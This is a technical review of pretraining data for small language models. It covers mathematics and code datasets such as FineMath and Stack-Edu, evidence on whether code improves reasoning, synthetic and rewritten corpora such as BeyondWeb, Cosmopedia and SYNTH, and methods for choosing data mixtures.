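The 5-point scale rates pages as material for school pupils. A page gets its third point for logical reasoning or problem solving, and its fourth for clear step-by-step solutions at a level up to early university. A research paper can score lower for being too advanced. FineMath-3+ contains every page that scored at least 3 and has 34 billion tokens, or about 0.5% of the re-extracted text. FineMath-4+ has about 10 billion. Applying the same classifier to InfiMM-WebMath produced two more sets, of 20.5 and 8.5 billion tokens.

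FineMath's deduplication was fairly light. MinHash pipelines usually sort a document's hash values into $r$ bands of $b$ values each and treat two documents as possible duplicates if every value in any one band matches. If the documents share a fraction $S$ of their word sequences, the probability of a match is

$$P = 1-(1-S^{b})^{r}$$

FineMath used one band of ten values, so $P = S^{10}$. This setting would catch two documents with 80% overlap only about 11% of the time, while the 20 bands of 13 values in Nemotron-CC-Math would catch them about 68% of the time. Zhou and colleagues tried six such settings on their own data and scored best with a middle one, which kept 26 billion tokens. The settings that kept 16 billion and 30 billion tokens both scored about 2 points lower.

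### Testing the mathematics sets

To compare mathematics datasets, Ben Allal and colleagues started each test from a copy of SmolLM2 saved after 3 trillion tokens of training. They trained it on 60 billion tokens from the dataset under test and 40 billion from the earlier mixture while lowering the learning rate to zero. This method, called annealing, shows the effect of new data relatively quickly. Training small models from scratch would show very little about the datasets, because all the models would score close to zero.

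Training on FineMath-4+ produced twice the GSM8K score and six times the MATH score that training on InfiMM-WebMath did. Every version of FineMath also beat both older datasets on the science and mathematics questions in MMLU. The sixfold gain on MATH started from a very low score. In its main training run, SmolLM2 was still below 5% on MATH after 10 trillion tokens.

Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues ran a similar test on a model with 8 billion parameters that had already trained on 9 trillion tokens, including mathematics. They trained it on another 100 billion tokens, with each dataset supplying 30%. MBPP consists of basic Python problems, and MBPP+ checks the answers more thoroughly.

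| Test | OpenWebMath | MegaMath-Web-Pro | FineMath-4+ | Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 71.4 | 73.5 | 76.0 | 76.3 |
| MATH | 29.2 | 34.0 | 35.8 | 40.6 |
| MMLU | 65.6 | 66.8 | 66.7 | 67.6 |
| MBPP | 53.1 | 52.5 | 53.4 | 53.5 |
| MBPP+ | 43.8 | 46.0 | 28.9 | 45.1 |

FineMath still beats OpenWebMath on both mathematics tests, but its scores are 5 to 7 points higher rather than multiples of OpenWebMath's, because a model that can already do some mathematics has less room to improve.

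The MBPP+ result is odd. Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues attribute their dataset's advantage on code to the program snippets that older extraction methods lost. But losing snippets should also have lowered FineMath's score on MBPP, where it does as well as the other datasets. A quirk in formatting or scoring seems at least as likely to explain the MBPP+ result.

Rankings among the newer datasets are also less certain than they look, because developers tend to find that their own dataset performs best. Zhou and colleagues found that MegaMath-Web-Pro beat FineMath by at least 4 points, while Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues found FineMath ahead on both mathematics tests. *Reproducing Finemath*, an attempt to rebuild the dataset, offers some outside support for FineMath. FineMath-3+ scored best on GSM8K, and a recreated version of the two-stage classifier did better than the original on the same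 pool of pages.

FineMath is no longer the leading dataset, but MegaMath-Web-Pro and Nemotron-CC-Math both use its classifier to select pages, and *daVinci-LLM* (2026) describes a model trained partly on the resulting Nemotron sets. Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ uses the same grade cutoff as FineMath-4+, so its lead on MATH presumably comes from other changes. Its pipeline uses a text-only browser to preserve the layout of each page, and a 14-billion-parameter model then cleans up the text and converts the formulas to LaTeX. The dataset is also more than five times as large as FineMath-4+, so the test run did not have to repeat it, but went through FineMath-4+ about three times.

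### Stack-Edu

Code is much easier to find than mathematics. StarCoderData has 250 billion tokens in 80 programming languages, taken from public GitHub projects. Its successor, StarCoder2Data, has 900 billion tokens. Much public code is repetitive or consists of settings files, so Ben Allal and colleagues built Stack-Edu by filtering StarCoder2Data for educational value.

They took the 15 largest programming languages, about 450 billion tokens, and scored the files with the per-language classifiers described earlier. The grading instructions favor code that could teach programming. Valid code earns one point, a well-structured program with some comments can earn three, and step-by-step explanations can bring the score to five. Keeping files with at least 3 points, or 2 for Java, left about 125 billion tokens.

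They then annealed the 3-trillion-token checkpoint on 200 billion tokens of code, divided equally among the languages, with and without the filter. They tested Python on HumanEval and the rest on MultiPL-E, which translates coding problems into other languages.

| Language | Tokens before filtering (billions) | Tokens after (billions) | Score before | Score after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Python | 50.6 | 21.8 | 20.7 | 25.6 |
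| C++ | 69.7 | 16.0 | 16.7 | 24.8 |
| JavaScript | 45.3 | 11.1 | 18.2 | 22.4 |
| Java | 45.6 | 42.1 | 17.6 | 22.7 |

HumanEval has only 164 problems, so the Python gain is about eight more correct answers. The gains are unlikely to be due to chance because they appear in all four languages, although the tests share most of their problems. The tests also require short, self-contained functions, similar to the code that scores well under the grading instructions. The results are much weaker evidence of performance on a large program spread over many files.

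The Java figure looks wrong. The published sizes for the 15 languages add up to about 157 billion tokens, not 125 billion, and removing 8% of the Java files seems unlikely to raise the score by 5 points. A Java set of about 10 billion tokens would bring the total to about 125 billion.

### Does code improve reasoning in ordinary language?

Developers often include code in the training data even for models not meant for programming, because they expect it to improve general reasoning. This is plausible, since following a program requires tracking values through a series of exact steps. The best-known evidence comes from Aryabumi, Su and colleagues (2025), in *To Code, or Not to Code?*, first released in 2024. They trained six models with 470 million parameters on 200 billion tokens each, with code making up between 0% and 100% of the data. They averaged scores on 11 tests of reasoning in ordinary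 language and two tests of factual knowledge.

The model trained on 25% code did best on reasoning, scoring 3.4% higher than the model trained on none. Factual knowledge fell by 3.4% at 25% code and by 31% at 75%. These changes are relative, so a 3.4% gain would raise an average score of 50 to 51.7.

The better-known 8.2% gain in reasoning comes from a different experiment, in which a model trained first on equal parts code and text, then on text with 10% code. A model trained on half code throughout gained only 3.2% over the text-only baseline. Much of the larger gain therefore seems to depend on the order of the data, so it is of little use for deciding how much code to put in a fixed mixture.

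Some later work supports a moderate amount of code. *Not-Just-Scaling Laws* (2025), which combines an analysis of existing models with training runs at 460 million parameters, puts the best share of code for ordinary-language tasks at 15% to 25%. Zhou and colleagues found that raising the share of mathematics-related code from zero to 20% lifted their 1-billion-parameter model's average on written mathematics solutions only from 19.0 to 19.5. At one-third code, the average fell to 16.4. When the model could solve problems by writing Python, 20% code helped more, raising the average from 15.6 to 18.4.

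Petty, van Steenkiste and Linzen (2024), in *How Does Code Pretraining Affect Language Model Task Performance?*, used tighter controls. They trained models with 374 million parameters from five random starting points for each mixture of code and text. In one set of runs, code replaced ordinary text. In another, they added code to the same 132 billion tokens of text. More code improved multi-digit arithmetic and the translation of sentences into logical notation, but lowered scores on tasks that depend on grammar, word parts, implied meaning or general knowledge.

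These losses also appeared when code was added to the same amount of text, so a shortage of text cannot fully explain them. The code seems to compete for the model's limited capacity. In the runs where code replaced text, more code widened the spread of results across all multiple-choice tasks and improved the strongest quarter of those results, but the average did not change significantly.

### The 2026 challenge

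The most direct challenge comes from *What Really Improves Mathematical Reasoning* (Zhao, Fang and colleagues, 2026). Zhao and colleagues suspected that earlier studies had used "code" to cover both pure program files and pages that mix code with explanations, such as tutorials and question-and-answer pages. Aryabumi and colleagues, for instance, counted web formats such as Markdown and HTML, which contain plenty of ordinary writing. Zhao and colleagues separated the two kinds of data, removed only the pure program files, and added more of everything else to keep the total number of training tokens fixed. In a separate run, they removed mathematics in the same way.

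| Test | 1B, all data | 1B, no pure code | 1B, no mathematics | 5B, all data | 5B, no pure code | 5B, no mathematics |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval | 24.4 | 2.4 | 9.2 | 48.8 | 25.0 | 49.4 |
| GSM8K | 27.0 | 29.6 | 11.0 | 64.6 | 63.1 | 44.3 |
| MATH-500 | 22.8 | 25.6 | 3.0 | 38.0 | 45.4 | 11.6 |
| MMLU | 33.9 | 39.5 | 33.9 | 52.0 | 53.8 | 52.3 |
| ARC (challenge) | 28.5 | 36.3 | 34.2 | 58.3 | 61.0 | 60.0 |
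| HellaSwag | 47.4 | 48.9 | 49.0 | 61.6 | 62.8 | 63.0 |

Removing pure code severely weakened the 1-billion-parameter model's programming but raised its MMLU score by almost 6 points and its ARC score by almost 8. The 5-billion-parameter model gained about 2 and 3 points. If code competes with other material for capacity, the smaller model should gain more from removing it, because it has less capacity.

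The evidence on mathematics is weaker. Zhao and colleagues report that the 1-billion-parameter model's overall mathematics score rose from 20.1 to 25.1 without pure code. But the seven tests for which they list separate scores average 24.1 with pure code and 25.4 without it, so those tests don't explain most of the reported gain. Scores on the hardest of the seven, OlympiadBench, fell from 4.2 to 0.6. The training data that replaced the code also included more mathematics, which could raise the scores on its own. The published results list identical programming averages for two larger models, which looks like a copying error.

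The two sides disagree less than it first appears because they tested different replacements. Aryabumi and colleagues replaced general text with code, while Zhao and colleagues replaced pure code with a mixture that included mathematics and explained code. Code may well be more useful than average web text and less useful than well-chosen text about mathematics or science. Zhao and colleagues also credit explained code for the gains in earlier studies, but their code comparison cannot confirm this because both sides of it included explained code.

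The effects also vary between similar tests. *The Magic Correlations* (2026) compares models trained on data containing 25%, 35% and 45% code. At 1 billion parameters, models trained on more code tended to score lower on two tests of how sentences relate to each other (correlations of −0.53 and −0.68) but slightly higher on a third (0.25). These figures are rough because they are based on only three proportions of code.

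Training on code may help more specifically with tool calls, the formatted requests a model uses to operate other software. *Keyword Harnesses Fail Open* (2026) argues that these requests consist largely of brackets, quotation marks and colons in patterns that are common in code but rare in prose. This is an explanation, not a measurement, and Petty and colleagues found that code hardly improved how well their models matched brackets in logical notation. On present evidence, a developer of a small model should include code because users want help with code, and should not count on much improvement in other tasks.

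### Narrow gains and small datasets

Mathematics data can also lower scores on other tests. In the table above, removing it raised the 1-billion-parameter model's ARC score by almost 6 points. SmolLM2 showed a smaller effect during its last trillion training tokens, when mathematics and code made up 38% of the data. Ben Allal and colleagues report that GSM8K rose from 10.0% to 32.6%, while Jeopardy, a trivia test, fell from 25.5% to 23.4%, the only drop among 15 tests.

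Such losses may be avoidable. Hugging Face trained Llama 3.2 3B on another 160 billion tokens, 60% from FineMath and InfiMM-WebMath and 40% from FineWeb-Edu. It describes the new model as better than the original at mathematics and similar in reasoning, knowledge and common sense. The general text in FineWeb-Edu probably helped preserve those abilities, and a 3-billion-parameter model also has more capacity than the smallest ones.

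Even within mathematics, curated data can raise scores on some benchmarks and lower them on others. Zhao and colleagues trained a fastText classifier to tell code from prose, then used it to select mathematical texts with a code-like structure. They replaced part of their mathematics data with these texts, keeping the overall share of mathematics the same. Scores rose by 23% on MATH and 48% on OlympiadBench, in relative terms, but fell by 6% on GSM8K. The selected texts were about five times as long as those in the comparison corpus, so the gains on the harder tests may have come from longer worked solutions rather than from the code-like structure.

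The hardest problem to fix is dataset size. The table below shows how much of an 11-trillion-token run each dataset could fill in five passes. The dataset sizes come from Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, and five passes is the upper end of the range that Ben Allal and colleagues aimed for.

| Dataset | Unique tokens (billions) | Share of the run after five passes |
|---|---|---|
| FineMath-4+ | 9.6 | 0.4% |
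| OpenWebMath | 14.7 | 0.7% |
| FineMath-3+ | 34 | 1.5% |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-4+ | 52.3 | 2.4% |
| Nemotron-CC-Math-3+ | 133.3 | 6.1% |
| MegaMath-Web | 263.9 | 12.0% |

This is one reason developers often save their best mathematics data for the end of training. Even then, repetition can be a problem. In the annealing tests, the model trained on the 8.5-billion-token InfiMM-WebMath set stopped improving after 80 billion tokens. Ben Allal and colleagues estimate this as roughly ten epochs, but it was closer to six if only 60% of those tokens were mathematics. Data is also limited for some programming languages. Stack-Edu has only 1.6 billion tokens of Ruby, so SmolLM2's training initially went back to the unfiltered files for Ruby and five other languages.

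Lowering the quality standard to get more data does not reliably improve results. In a longer test by Karimi Mahabadi and colleagues, which used 90 billion tokens of mathematics, the model trained on the huge MegaMath-Web dataset scored 31.6% on MATH, while the one trained on OpenWebMath scored 34.2%, even though its run repeated the data about six times. But a small, high-quality dataset may not be enough either. *Front-Loading Reasoning* (2025) reports that a small set of high-quality reasoning examples gave only a modest improvement during pretraining, while larger and more varied sets gave the biggest gains.

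Some developers now produce new mathematical text instead of searching for more. *Limite 1B* (2026) describes a 1-billion-parameter mathematics model trained on 236 billion tokens, far more than FineMath could supply without heavy repetition. Its data mixture is 46% questions with answers, some of them synthetic, and only 35% filtered web pages. Language models rewrote about two fifths of those pages.

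## Synthetic text

When there are too few good web pages, a developer can use a language model to write more training text. *BeyondWeb* (Maini, Dorna and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes two ways of doing this. In the generator-driven approach, the model writes new textbooks, exercises or stories from a prompt, using facts it learned in training. In source rephrasing, or rewriting, the model turns an existing web page into cleaner prose or another format, and the facts come mostly from the page.

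Suppose a developer wants text about bicycle punctures. Generating it takes three steps:

1. Collect topics, often keywords or short extracts from web pages, so that the output covers many subjects. "Bicycle punctures" is one of them.
2. Combine each topic with a format and an audience in a prompt, such as a textbook section for twelve-year-olds with an exercise at the end.
3. Run the prompts through the model and discard failed or repetitive outputs. A good output might begin, "A tyre goes flat when air escapes from the inner tube, usually because a thorn or a piece of glass has made a small hole."

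Rewriting starts from a page instead:

1. Choose a page, such as a forum post that reads, "rear tyre flat AGAIN lol. rim tape had slipped n a spoke was poking the tube. new tape, no flats since march!!"
2. Run it through the model with an instruction to keep the facts and change the form. In encyclopedic prose, it might become, "Repeated punctures can occur when the rim tape slips and lets a spoke press against the inner tube." In question-and-answer form, it might become, "Why might a new tube keep going flat? The rim tape may have slipped and exposed a spoke."
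3. Discard bad outputs and, usually, mix the rest with ordinary web text.

The generated section is tidy but probably repeats what many cycling guides already cover. The rewritten post keeps an unusual detail about rim tape. The model can make mistakes in both cases, but the developer can check the rewritten post against the original page.

### From phi-1 to Cosmopedia

The generator-driven approach came first. In 2023, TinyStories trained very small models on simple stories written by OpenAI's GPT-4, and Microsoft soon applied the idea to code. Its phi-1 model had 1.3 billion parameters and about 7 billion tokens of training data. Most of the data was code that a classifier had selected from the web, but about 1 billion tokens were Python textbooks and exercises written by GPT-3.5. Microsoft trained the model on several passes through the data, roughly 50 billion tokens in total, and reported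 50.6% on HumanEval.

Later that year Microsoft extended the method to general knowledge and common sense with phi-1.5, a model of the same size. It added about 20 billion tokens of synthetic textbooks and trained the model for 150 billion tokens. Phi-1.5 scored 73.4% on WinoGrande, against 69.1% for Meta's Llama 2 7B, which had more than five times as many parameters and was trained on 2 trillion tokens. Llama 2 7B scored higher on MMLU, 45.3% to 37.6%. Some researchers suspected that test questions had leaked into the phi data, which Microsoft did not release.

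Cosmopedia was Hugging Face's open attempt to reproduce the phi data. Mistral AI's open-weight model Mixtral 8x7B Instruct generated more than 39 million textbooks, blog posts and stories from prompts based on web extracts. Counts for the second version range from 27 to 30 billion tokens. *It's All Training* (2026) describes Cosmopedia-1b, a small model trained on the first version, as an open reproduction of the phi-1.5 recipe. It also notes that Microsoft brought curated web data back in later phi models.

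Hugging Face used very little synthetic text in SmolLM2. Ben Allal and colleagues report that Cosmopedia v2 made up 4% of the last training stage, which ran from 10 to 11 trillion tokens. This was about 40 billion tokens, or 0.4% of the whole run. Another 0.02% of that stage was AugGSM8K, an expanded version of GSM8K's training questions. SmolLM2's scores therefore come mainly from filtered web text, code and mathematics, although grades from a Llama model influenced the filtering. Synthetic text may matter more to the smaller versions of SmolLM2, with 135 and 360 million parameters, because their data included Cosmopedia throughout training.

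### Rewriting web pages

Generating new text at scale is expensive, and it limits the data to what the generating model has learned and tends to write about. Rewriting existing text became popular because it avoids some of these problems. An early method, WRAP, uses a fairly small model to rewrite web pages in several styles, including questions and answers. *Rephrasing the Web* (2024), which introduced WRAP, attributes the gains partly to higher-quality text and partly to a variety of styles that closely reflects the style of the tests. The similarity to the tests is a reason for caution, because a model could improve on tests written as questions without learning much more about the world.

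Nvidia used rewriting on a much larger scale in *Nemotron-CC*. Its best-known prompts ask a model to do one of the following with a web page:

- write varied questions about it, with answers
- condense it
- extract its knowledge into textbook-style passages
- arrange its main facts in a list
- paraphrase it in the style of Wikipedia.

The portion made from high-quality pages has 1.5 trillion tokens, about 50 times as many as Cosmopedia.

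Maini and colleagues at DatologyAI, a company that sells data curation, compared these datasets with BeyondWeb, their own rewriting method. BeyondWeb rewrites text in several ways, such as changing its format, making its tone more instructive and making its prose denser. In each run with synthetic text, that text made up 40% of the training tokens, and the other 60% came from RedPajama, a lightly curated web corpus. The table gives average accuracy on 14 tests.

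| Training data | 1B model, 1T tokens | 3B model, 180B tokens | 8B model, 180B tokens |
|---|---|---|---|
| RedPajama only | 50.7 | 53.5 | 56.6 |
| With WRAP questions and answers | 52.5 | 55.3 | 58.4 |
| With Cosmopedia v2 | 52.2 | 55.8 | 58.6 |
| With Nemotron-CC synthetic text | 54.3 | 58.8 | 61.1 |
| With BeyondWeb | 57.4 | 60.8 | 63.7 |

Every kind of synthetic text beat RedPajama alone at every model size. BeyondWeb's 3-billion-parameter model also scored higher than 8-billion-parameter models trained on the same number of tokens from RedPajama, WRAP or Cosmopedia. An 8-billion-parameter model reached the same score with 23.2 billion tokens of the BeyondWeb mixture as with 180 billion tokens of RedPajama.

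However, the comparison favours BeyondWeb in a few ways. DatologyAI applied its method to a high-quality subset of DCLM that it had selected itself, while the WRAP text came from ordinary RedPajama pages, so BeyondWeb's lead over WRAP combines better selection with better rewriting. Cosmopedia v2 was also too small for the longest run, in which the 1-billion-parameter model needed 400 billion synthetic tokens, or about 15 passes over the dataset. RedPajama is also a weak baseline, so these results cannot show how much rewriting would add to a well-filtered corpus.

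Some smaller experiments separate these factors. Maini and colleagues trained 1-billion-parameter models on 20 billion tokens, half of them from a fixed set of high-quality web pages. The model averaged 45.5% when the other half repeated those pages and 49.2% when it consisted of rewritten versions of them. When the other half came from low-quality pages, the average was 45.6% without rewriting and 48.6% with it, so most of the gain came from rewriting rather than from better source pages. BeyondWeb reached 50.4%.

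Not every kind of synthetic text helps this much. In another run, adding model-written continuations of web pages gave 46.2%, no better than adding an equal amount of fresh web text. Raising the share of naturally conversational pages from under 4% to 50% improved the average by only 0.9 points. This makes it less likely that rewriting helps simply by making the data sound like dialogue, but it may still make the data match the tests more closely in other ways.

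### What share should be synthetic?

*Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training* (Kang, Ardalani and colleagues, 2025) is the largest controlled study of this question. Kang and colleagues trained more than 1,000 models, with 100 million to 3 billion parameters, on up to 200 billion tokens. They used a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model to produce three kinds of synthetic text: web pages rewritten as clear prose, web pages rewritten as questions and answers, and new textbook chapters on topics from the web. They mixed each kind with unfiltered Common Crawl text and measured the trained models' loss on natural English from other sources.

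Training on rewritten text alone was no faster than training on the crawl, but with larger token budgets, a mixture of one-third rewritten text and two-thirds crawl reached the same loss 5 to 10 times as fast as the crawl. Textbooks did worse than rewritten text. Training on textbooks alone gave a clearly higher loss than training on the crawl, and a mixture with 67% textbooks was also worse than the crawl. A mixture with 33% textbooks became better than the crawl after about 20 billion tokens.

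Kang and colleagues then searched for the best share more closely:

- For clear prose, it was about 30% throughout.
- For questions and answers, it fell from about 50% in small runs towards 30% in larger ones.
- For textbooks, it was often below 5% in small runs and rose with scale.

The 30% figure is less precise than it sounds. The search included 20% and 50% but nothing in between, so the estimate presumably involves some interpolation.

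Niklaus, Yamaguchi and colleagues (2026), in *How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?*, recommend much more synthetic text. They trained 1.2-billion-parameter models on 21 billion tokens and compared average scores on 12 tests. Their default mixture was half rewritten text and half FineWeb pages with educational grades of 4 or 5. When they varied the synthetic share from 10% to 90%, models did best between 60% and 80%, scoring 16.8 against 13.8 for DCLM. These scores are presumably adjusted for guessing, since DCLM's score of 9.25 on HellaSwag would otherwise be far below chance.

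The two recommendations can both be right, because the studies measured different things. Kang and colleagues measured how well a model predicts natural text, which puts a model trained mostly on questions and answers at a disadvantage, even if it has learned the same facts. Niklaus and colleagues, who also used better rewriting prompts, measured correct answers, which favours training on questions and exercises. A developer who cares mainly about benchmark scores would therefore choose a higher share of synthetic text than one who wants a good general model of language.

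Their comparison of prompts suggests that the form of the rewriting matters at least as much as the amount. In runs with equal parts synthetic and real text, Nemotron-CC's question-and-answer prompt scored 14.58, but its other four prompts scored between 11.81 and 13.17, below DCLM. Four new formats beat DCLM: mathematical word problems (15.31), tables followed by a question (14.83), lists of frequently asked questions (14.45) and tutorials (14.30). Repeated runs of the same recipe differed by roughly 0.2 to 0.5 points, so the word problems' lead is probably real, but the order of the question lists and tutorials is not reliable.

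These gains are uneven. With a better generator, the table format raised the score on SQuAD v2, a test of finding answers in a passage, by 18.7 points over DCLM, which alone adds about 1.6 points to the 12-test average. The same format lowered the score on HellaSwag, a common-sense test, from 9.25 to 7.66. Niklaus and colleagues warn against confusing better data with data that resembles the tests. They also found that adding natural text restored much of the lost performance on common sense. Tutorials alone scored 12.32, while an equal mixture of tutorials and web pages scored 14.30. Adding real text to word problems hardly changed the average.

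Rewriting could also stretch a limited supply of good pages. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, a model trained only on FineWeb pages graded 4 or 5 scored 11.82. Replacing half of those pages with tutorials made from pages graded 0 or 1 raised the score to 12.99. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (2026) similarly reports gains from training a 1.1-billion-parameter model on a small set of human-written pages and synthetic text made from them, including gains on tests that the synthetic text did not target. However, *Rephrasing natural text data with different languages and quality levels* reports that rewriting helps less as the source text improves. A developer who already has FineWeb-Edu or DCLM would therefore probably not get the large speed-ups seen over unfiltered web text.

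Most of these runs were short. The 1.2-billion-parameter models were trained on fewer than 20 tokens per parameter, compared with 6,500 for SmolLM2. The trillion-token runs with BeyondWeb offer some evidence about longer training. In those runs, the advantage of text in a single style, such as textbooks or questions and answers, levelled off or declined, while the more varied BeyondWeb data kept its lead. For still longer runs, the evidence comes mostly from developers' choices. DatologyAI's *Eating the Rainbow* describes a corpus for Arcee AI's Trinity models that pairs over 10 trillion synthetic tokens with 10 trillion curated web tokens. This shows that a synthetic share of about half is practical at full scale, but not that it is best.

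### SYNTH, a corpus without web text

The French company Pleias took synthetic training much further. Its SYNTH corpus has almost 80 billion tokens, all of them synthetic, and starts from about 58,000 Wikipedia articles. Most come from a list of 50,000 "vital" articles chosen by Wikipedia's volunteers. *It's All Training* describes how Pleias built the main part:

1. Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, a much larger model, produced examples of questions, reasoning and answers. Across all tasks, this took about 81,000 requests.
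2. Pleias used the examples to fine-tune smaller models. The one that writes questions has 12 billion parameters.
3. The smaller models went over every selected passage about 100 times. Each time, a random choice of question type, difficulty, reader, language and style made the result different.
4. A second model wrote an answer with a trace of its reasoning, using the passage and a related one from another part of the collection.

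About a fifth of the questions call for a refusal, a correction or a cautious answer, so that the model does not learn to answer every question confidently. Other parts of SYNTH cover arithmetic, editing, creative writing and questions about supplied documents. *SYNTH* (2025), the announcement of the corpus, explains that Pleias left out code because it would have delayed the release.

The models trained on SYNTH include Monad, with 56 million parameters, the main Baguettotron models, with 321 million and 594 million, and a 13-billion-parameter model that uses only about 1 billion parameters for each token. The 594-million-parameter Baguettotron trained on 158 billion tokens, or about two passes over SYNTH, and scored 42.2% on 22 multiple-choice tests and 24.3% on 8 tests with open answers. In the same evaluation, Pleias's models trailed Qwen3-0.6B by 4.7 points on multiple choice and 0.7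 points on open answers. Qwen3-0.6B is about the same size as that Baguettotron but trained on more than 200 times as many tokens.

As a control, Pleias also trained two identical 594-million-parameter models, one on English Wikipedia and one on educational PDF documents, and then fine-tuned both to answer questions.

| Training data | Multiple choice (22 tests) | Open answers (8 tests) |
|---|---|---|
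| Wikipedia | 26.1 | 10.2 |
| Educational PDFs | 25.1 | 13.5 |
| SYNTH | 42.2 | 24.3 |

The multiple-choice gap is hard to interpret because the two control models scored close to chance. Small models trained on ordinary text take a long time to learn to pick an answer by its letter, and SYNTH includes exercises in doing this. The fine-tuning may not have made up for this difference. The gap on open answers is better evidence that the model learned more per token from SYNTH, although practice in answering questions would help there too.

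SYNTH did much less well in an outside comparison of existing datasets by Niklaus and colleagues. It scored 10.03, below DCLM (13.77) and the best FineWeb pages (11.82), and not far above the worst FineWeb pages (8.83). Cosmopedia scored about the same, at 10.33. These tests mostly measure the probability a model assigns to each answer, without letting it reason first, so they may understate what a SYNTH model can do. But if a corpus does very well in one type of test and poorly in another, at least part of its advantage comes from format.

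SYNTH models also have little knowledge beyond the articles their corpus was built from. Pleias tested the 13-billion-parameter model on 500 subjects from the corpus and 600 Wikipedia subjects that were not in it. The model declined to answer about 20% of the first group and 67% of the second. When it answered, 82% of its checkable claims were correct for the first group and 62% for the second. OLMoE, which uses a similar number of parameters per token but was trained on web text, declined only 7% of the second group and was correct about 81% of the time. The ability to decline unfamiliar questions is valuable in a small model, but broad web text clearly supplied knowledge that SYNTH did not.

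The low token count also understates the compute involved. Training the 594-million-parameter Baguettotron took 843 GPU-hours. Generating SYNTH added another 1,536, which is only Baguettotron's share after Pleias divided the generation time among four models. The combined 2,379 GPU-hours are more than twice what either control model needed, and they exclude the requests to Gemini.

Combining web and synthetic text may suit small models better. *Nautile-370M* (2026) describes a 370-million-parameter model that trained first on about 350 billion tokens of FineWeb-Edu and then on about 250 billion tokens of SYNTH. The web text was meant to supply knowledge, and the synthetic text to teach the model to use that knowledge in reasoning and structured answers.

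### Is this distillation?

In distillation, a developer trains a model to imitate the outputs of a stronger teacher. Critics can reasonably say that training on synthetic text does the same thing less directly. Mixtral, GPT-4 and Gemini were trained on trillions of tokens, and a small model trained on their output benefits from that training even though its own token count doesn't include those tokens. Some developers accept this description. *Nautile-370M* reports using a teacher model to write about 4 million more documents in the style of SYNTH, and calls this effectively a form of distillation.

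The objection applies most clearly to generated text, where the teacher supplies the facts. Rewriting should depend less on the teacher's knowledge, because the facts are already on the page. Maini and colleagues tested this by having an 8-billion-parameter Llama model summarise web pages. Training on the summaries gave 46.7%, almost the same as the 47.1% from Cosmopedia, whose generator was much larger. Both training runs used 10 billion synthetic tokens and 10 billion tokens of web text. Much of Cosmopedia's benefit may therefore come from packing more information into each token, which does not require an especially knowledgeable teacher.

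If the quality of synthetic data depended mainly on the teacher's knowledge, larger generators should also produce better training data. Three groups have tested this by having models of different sizes rewrite text. Niklaus and colleagues ran the most thorough test, using Google's Gemma 3 family to turn web pages into mathematical word problems. They then trained models of four sizes on 21 billion tokens each.

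| Size of the generator | Score of 500M model | Score of 1.2B model | Score of 2.9B model | Score of 6.2B model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 270M | 10.96 | 13.80 | 13.80 | 14.39 |
| 1B | 12.14 | 15.31 | 15.97 | 16.85 |
| 4B | 11.50 | 15.06 | 14.75 | 16.69 |
| 12B | 11.49 | 14.68 | 16.40 | 17.06 |
| 27B | 11.50 | 14.76 | 15.72 | 16.69 |

The 270-million-parameter generator was too small, but generators larger than 1 billion parameters brought no consistent improvement. Maini and colleagues found a somewhat higher threshold with Llama models. Training on the rewritten text gave scores of 47.3% with a 1-billion-parameter generator, 48.8% with 3 billion and 49.2% with 8 billion. Kang and colleagues found that an 8-billion-parameter Llama generator worked better than a 3-billion-parameter one, while a 70-billion-parameter generator was no better for questions and answers and worse for clear prose.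 The threshold probably depends on the task. For example, a prompt that asks the generator to analyse a page and plan before rewriting it worked better with 4 billion parameters than with 1 billion.

A model's general ability is a poor guide to how well it generates training data. Among four models with 7 to 14 billion parameters tested by Maini and colleagues, OLMo 2 7B had the lowest benchmark average but produced the best training data, though only by a small margin. Niklaus and colleagues found larger differences among generators of about 1 to 2 billion parameters, of which SmolLM2 performed best. The variety of SmolLM2's outputs seems to have mattered more than their completeness. In one sample, only 68% of its word problems had complete solutions, compared with 100% for Qwen3. But in a larger sample, 7,619 of 10,000 Qwen3 outputs began with the word "Problem", while SmolLM2's outputs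 had 1,897 different openings.

Small generators also use less compute. Niklaus and colleagues used SmolLM2 to write FinePhrase, a public dataset of 486 billion tokens, in about 14,700 GPU-hours. REWIRE, an earlier dataset of 400 billion tokens written by a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, took roughly 352,000. At two operations per parameter per token, writing FinePhrase would take about 1.7 × 10²¹ operations, less than 2% of the compute used to train SmolLM2. Reading the source pages would add to this.

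For rewritten text, these experiments weaken the objection but do not remove it. The small generator, SmolLM2, was itself trained on 11 trillion tokens, and its rewriting ability may come from a much larger teacher. Niklaus and colleagues attribute that ability to SmolLM2's instruction data, which includes a large set of rewriting tasks. Ben Allal and colleagues used the 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen2.5 to write those examples. The experiments also used lightly trained models, which might not show differences in rare knowledge between a small teacher and a large one.

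*Synthetic Bootstrapped Pretraining* (Yang, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) provides a cleaner test of the objection because it uses no outside teacher. The researchers start with only a pretraining corpus, find pairs of related documents in it, and train a model to write the second document from the first. They apply that model to the whole corpus to create new text, then train on the original and synthetic documents together. Since the generator learned from the same corpus, any benefit would have to come from connections between documents that ordinary training had missed.

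## Choosing the mixture and changing it during training

The shares of filtered web pages, code, mathematics and synthetic text in the training mixture have to add up to 100%, so raising one means lowering another. A developer can compare mixtures on small models before the main run, or adjust the mixture during the main run based on the model's scores. Ai2 set most of Olmo 3's proportions in advance. Hugging Face adjusted SmolLM2's mixture during training because it could not afford several full-length runs to compare schedules.

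### Predicting scores from proportions

Chen, Murray and colleagues (2026), in *Olmix*, describe the method that Ai2 developed for Olmo 3. It treats the training data as a set of domains, which can be sources such as code or topics such as politics, and it has three steps:

1. Train many tiny models, called proxy models, each on a different random mixture of the domains, and test them all.
2. Fit a formula that predicts each test result from the proportions.
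3. Find the proportions with the best predicted average, ruling out any mixture that would repeat a domain too many times.

Models this small would be close to guessing on many tests, so the method measures bits per byte on the correct answers instead of accuracy. Lower is better. For test $i$ and $m$ domains with shares $p_1$ to $p_m$, the prediction is

$$\hat{f}_i(p) = c_i + \exp(a_{i1}p_1 + a_{i2}p_2 + \dots + a_{im}p_m)$$

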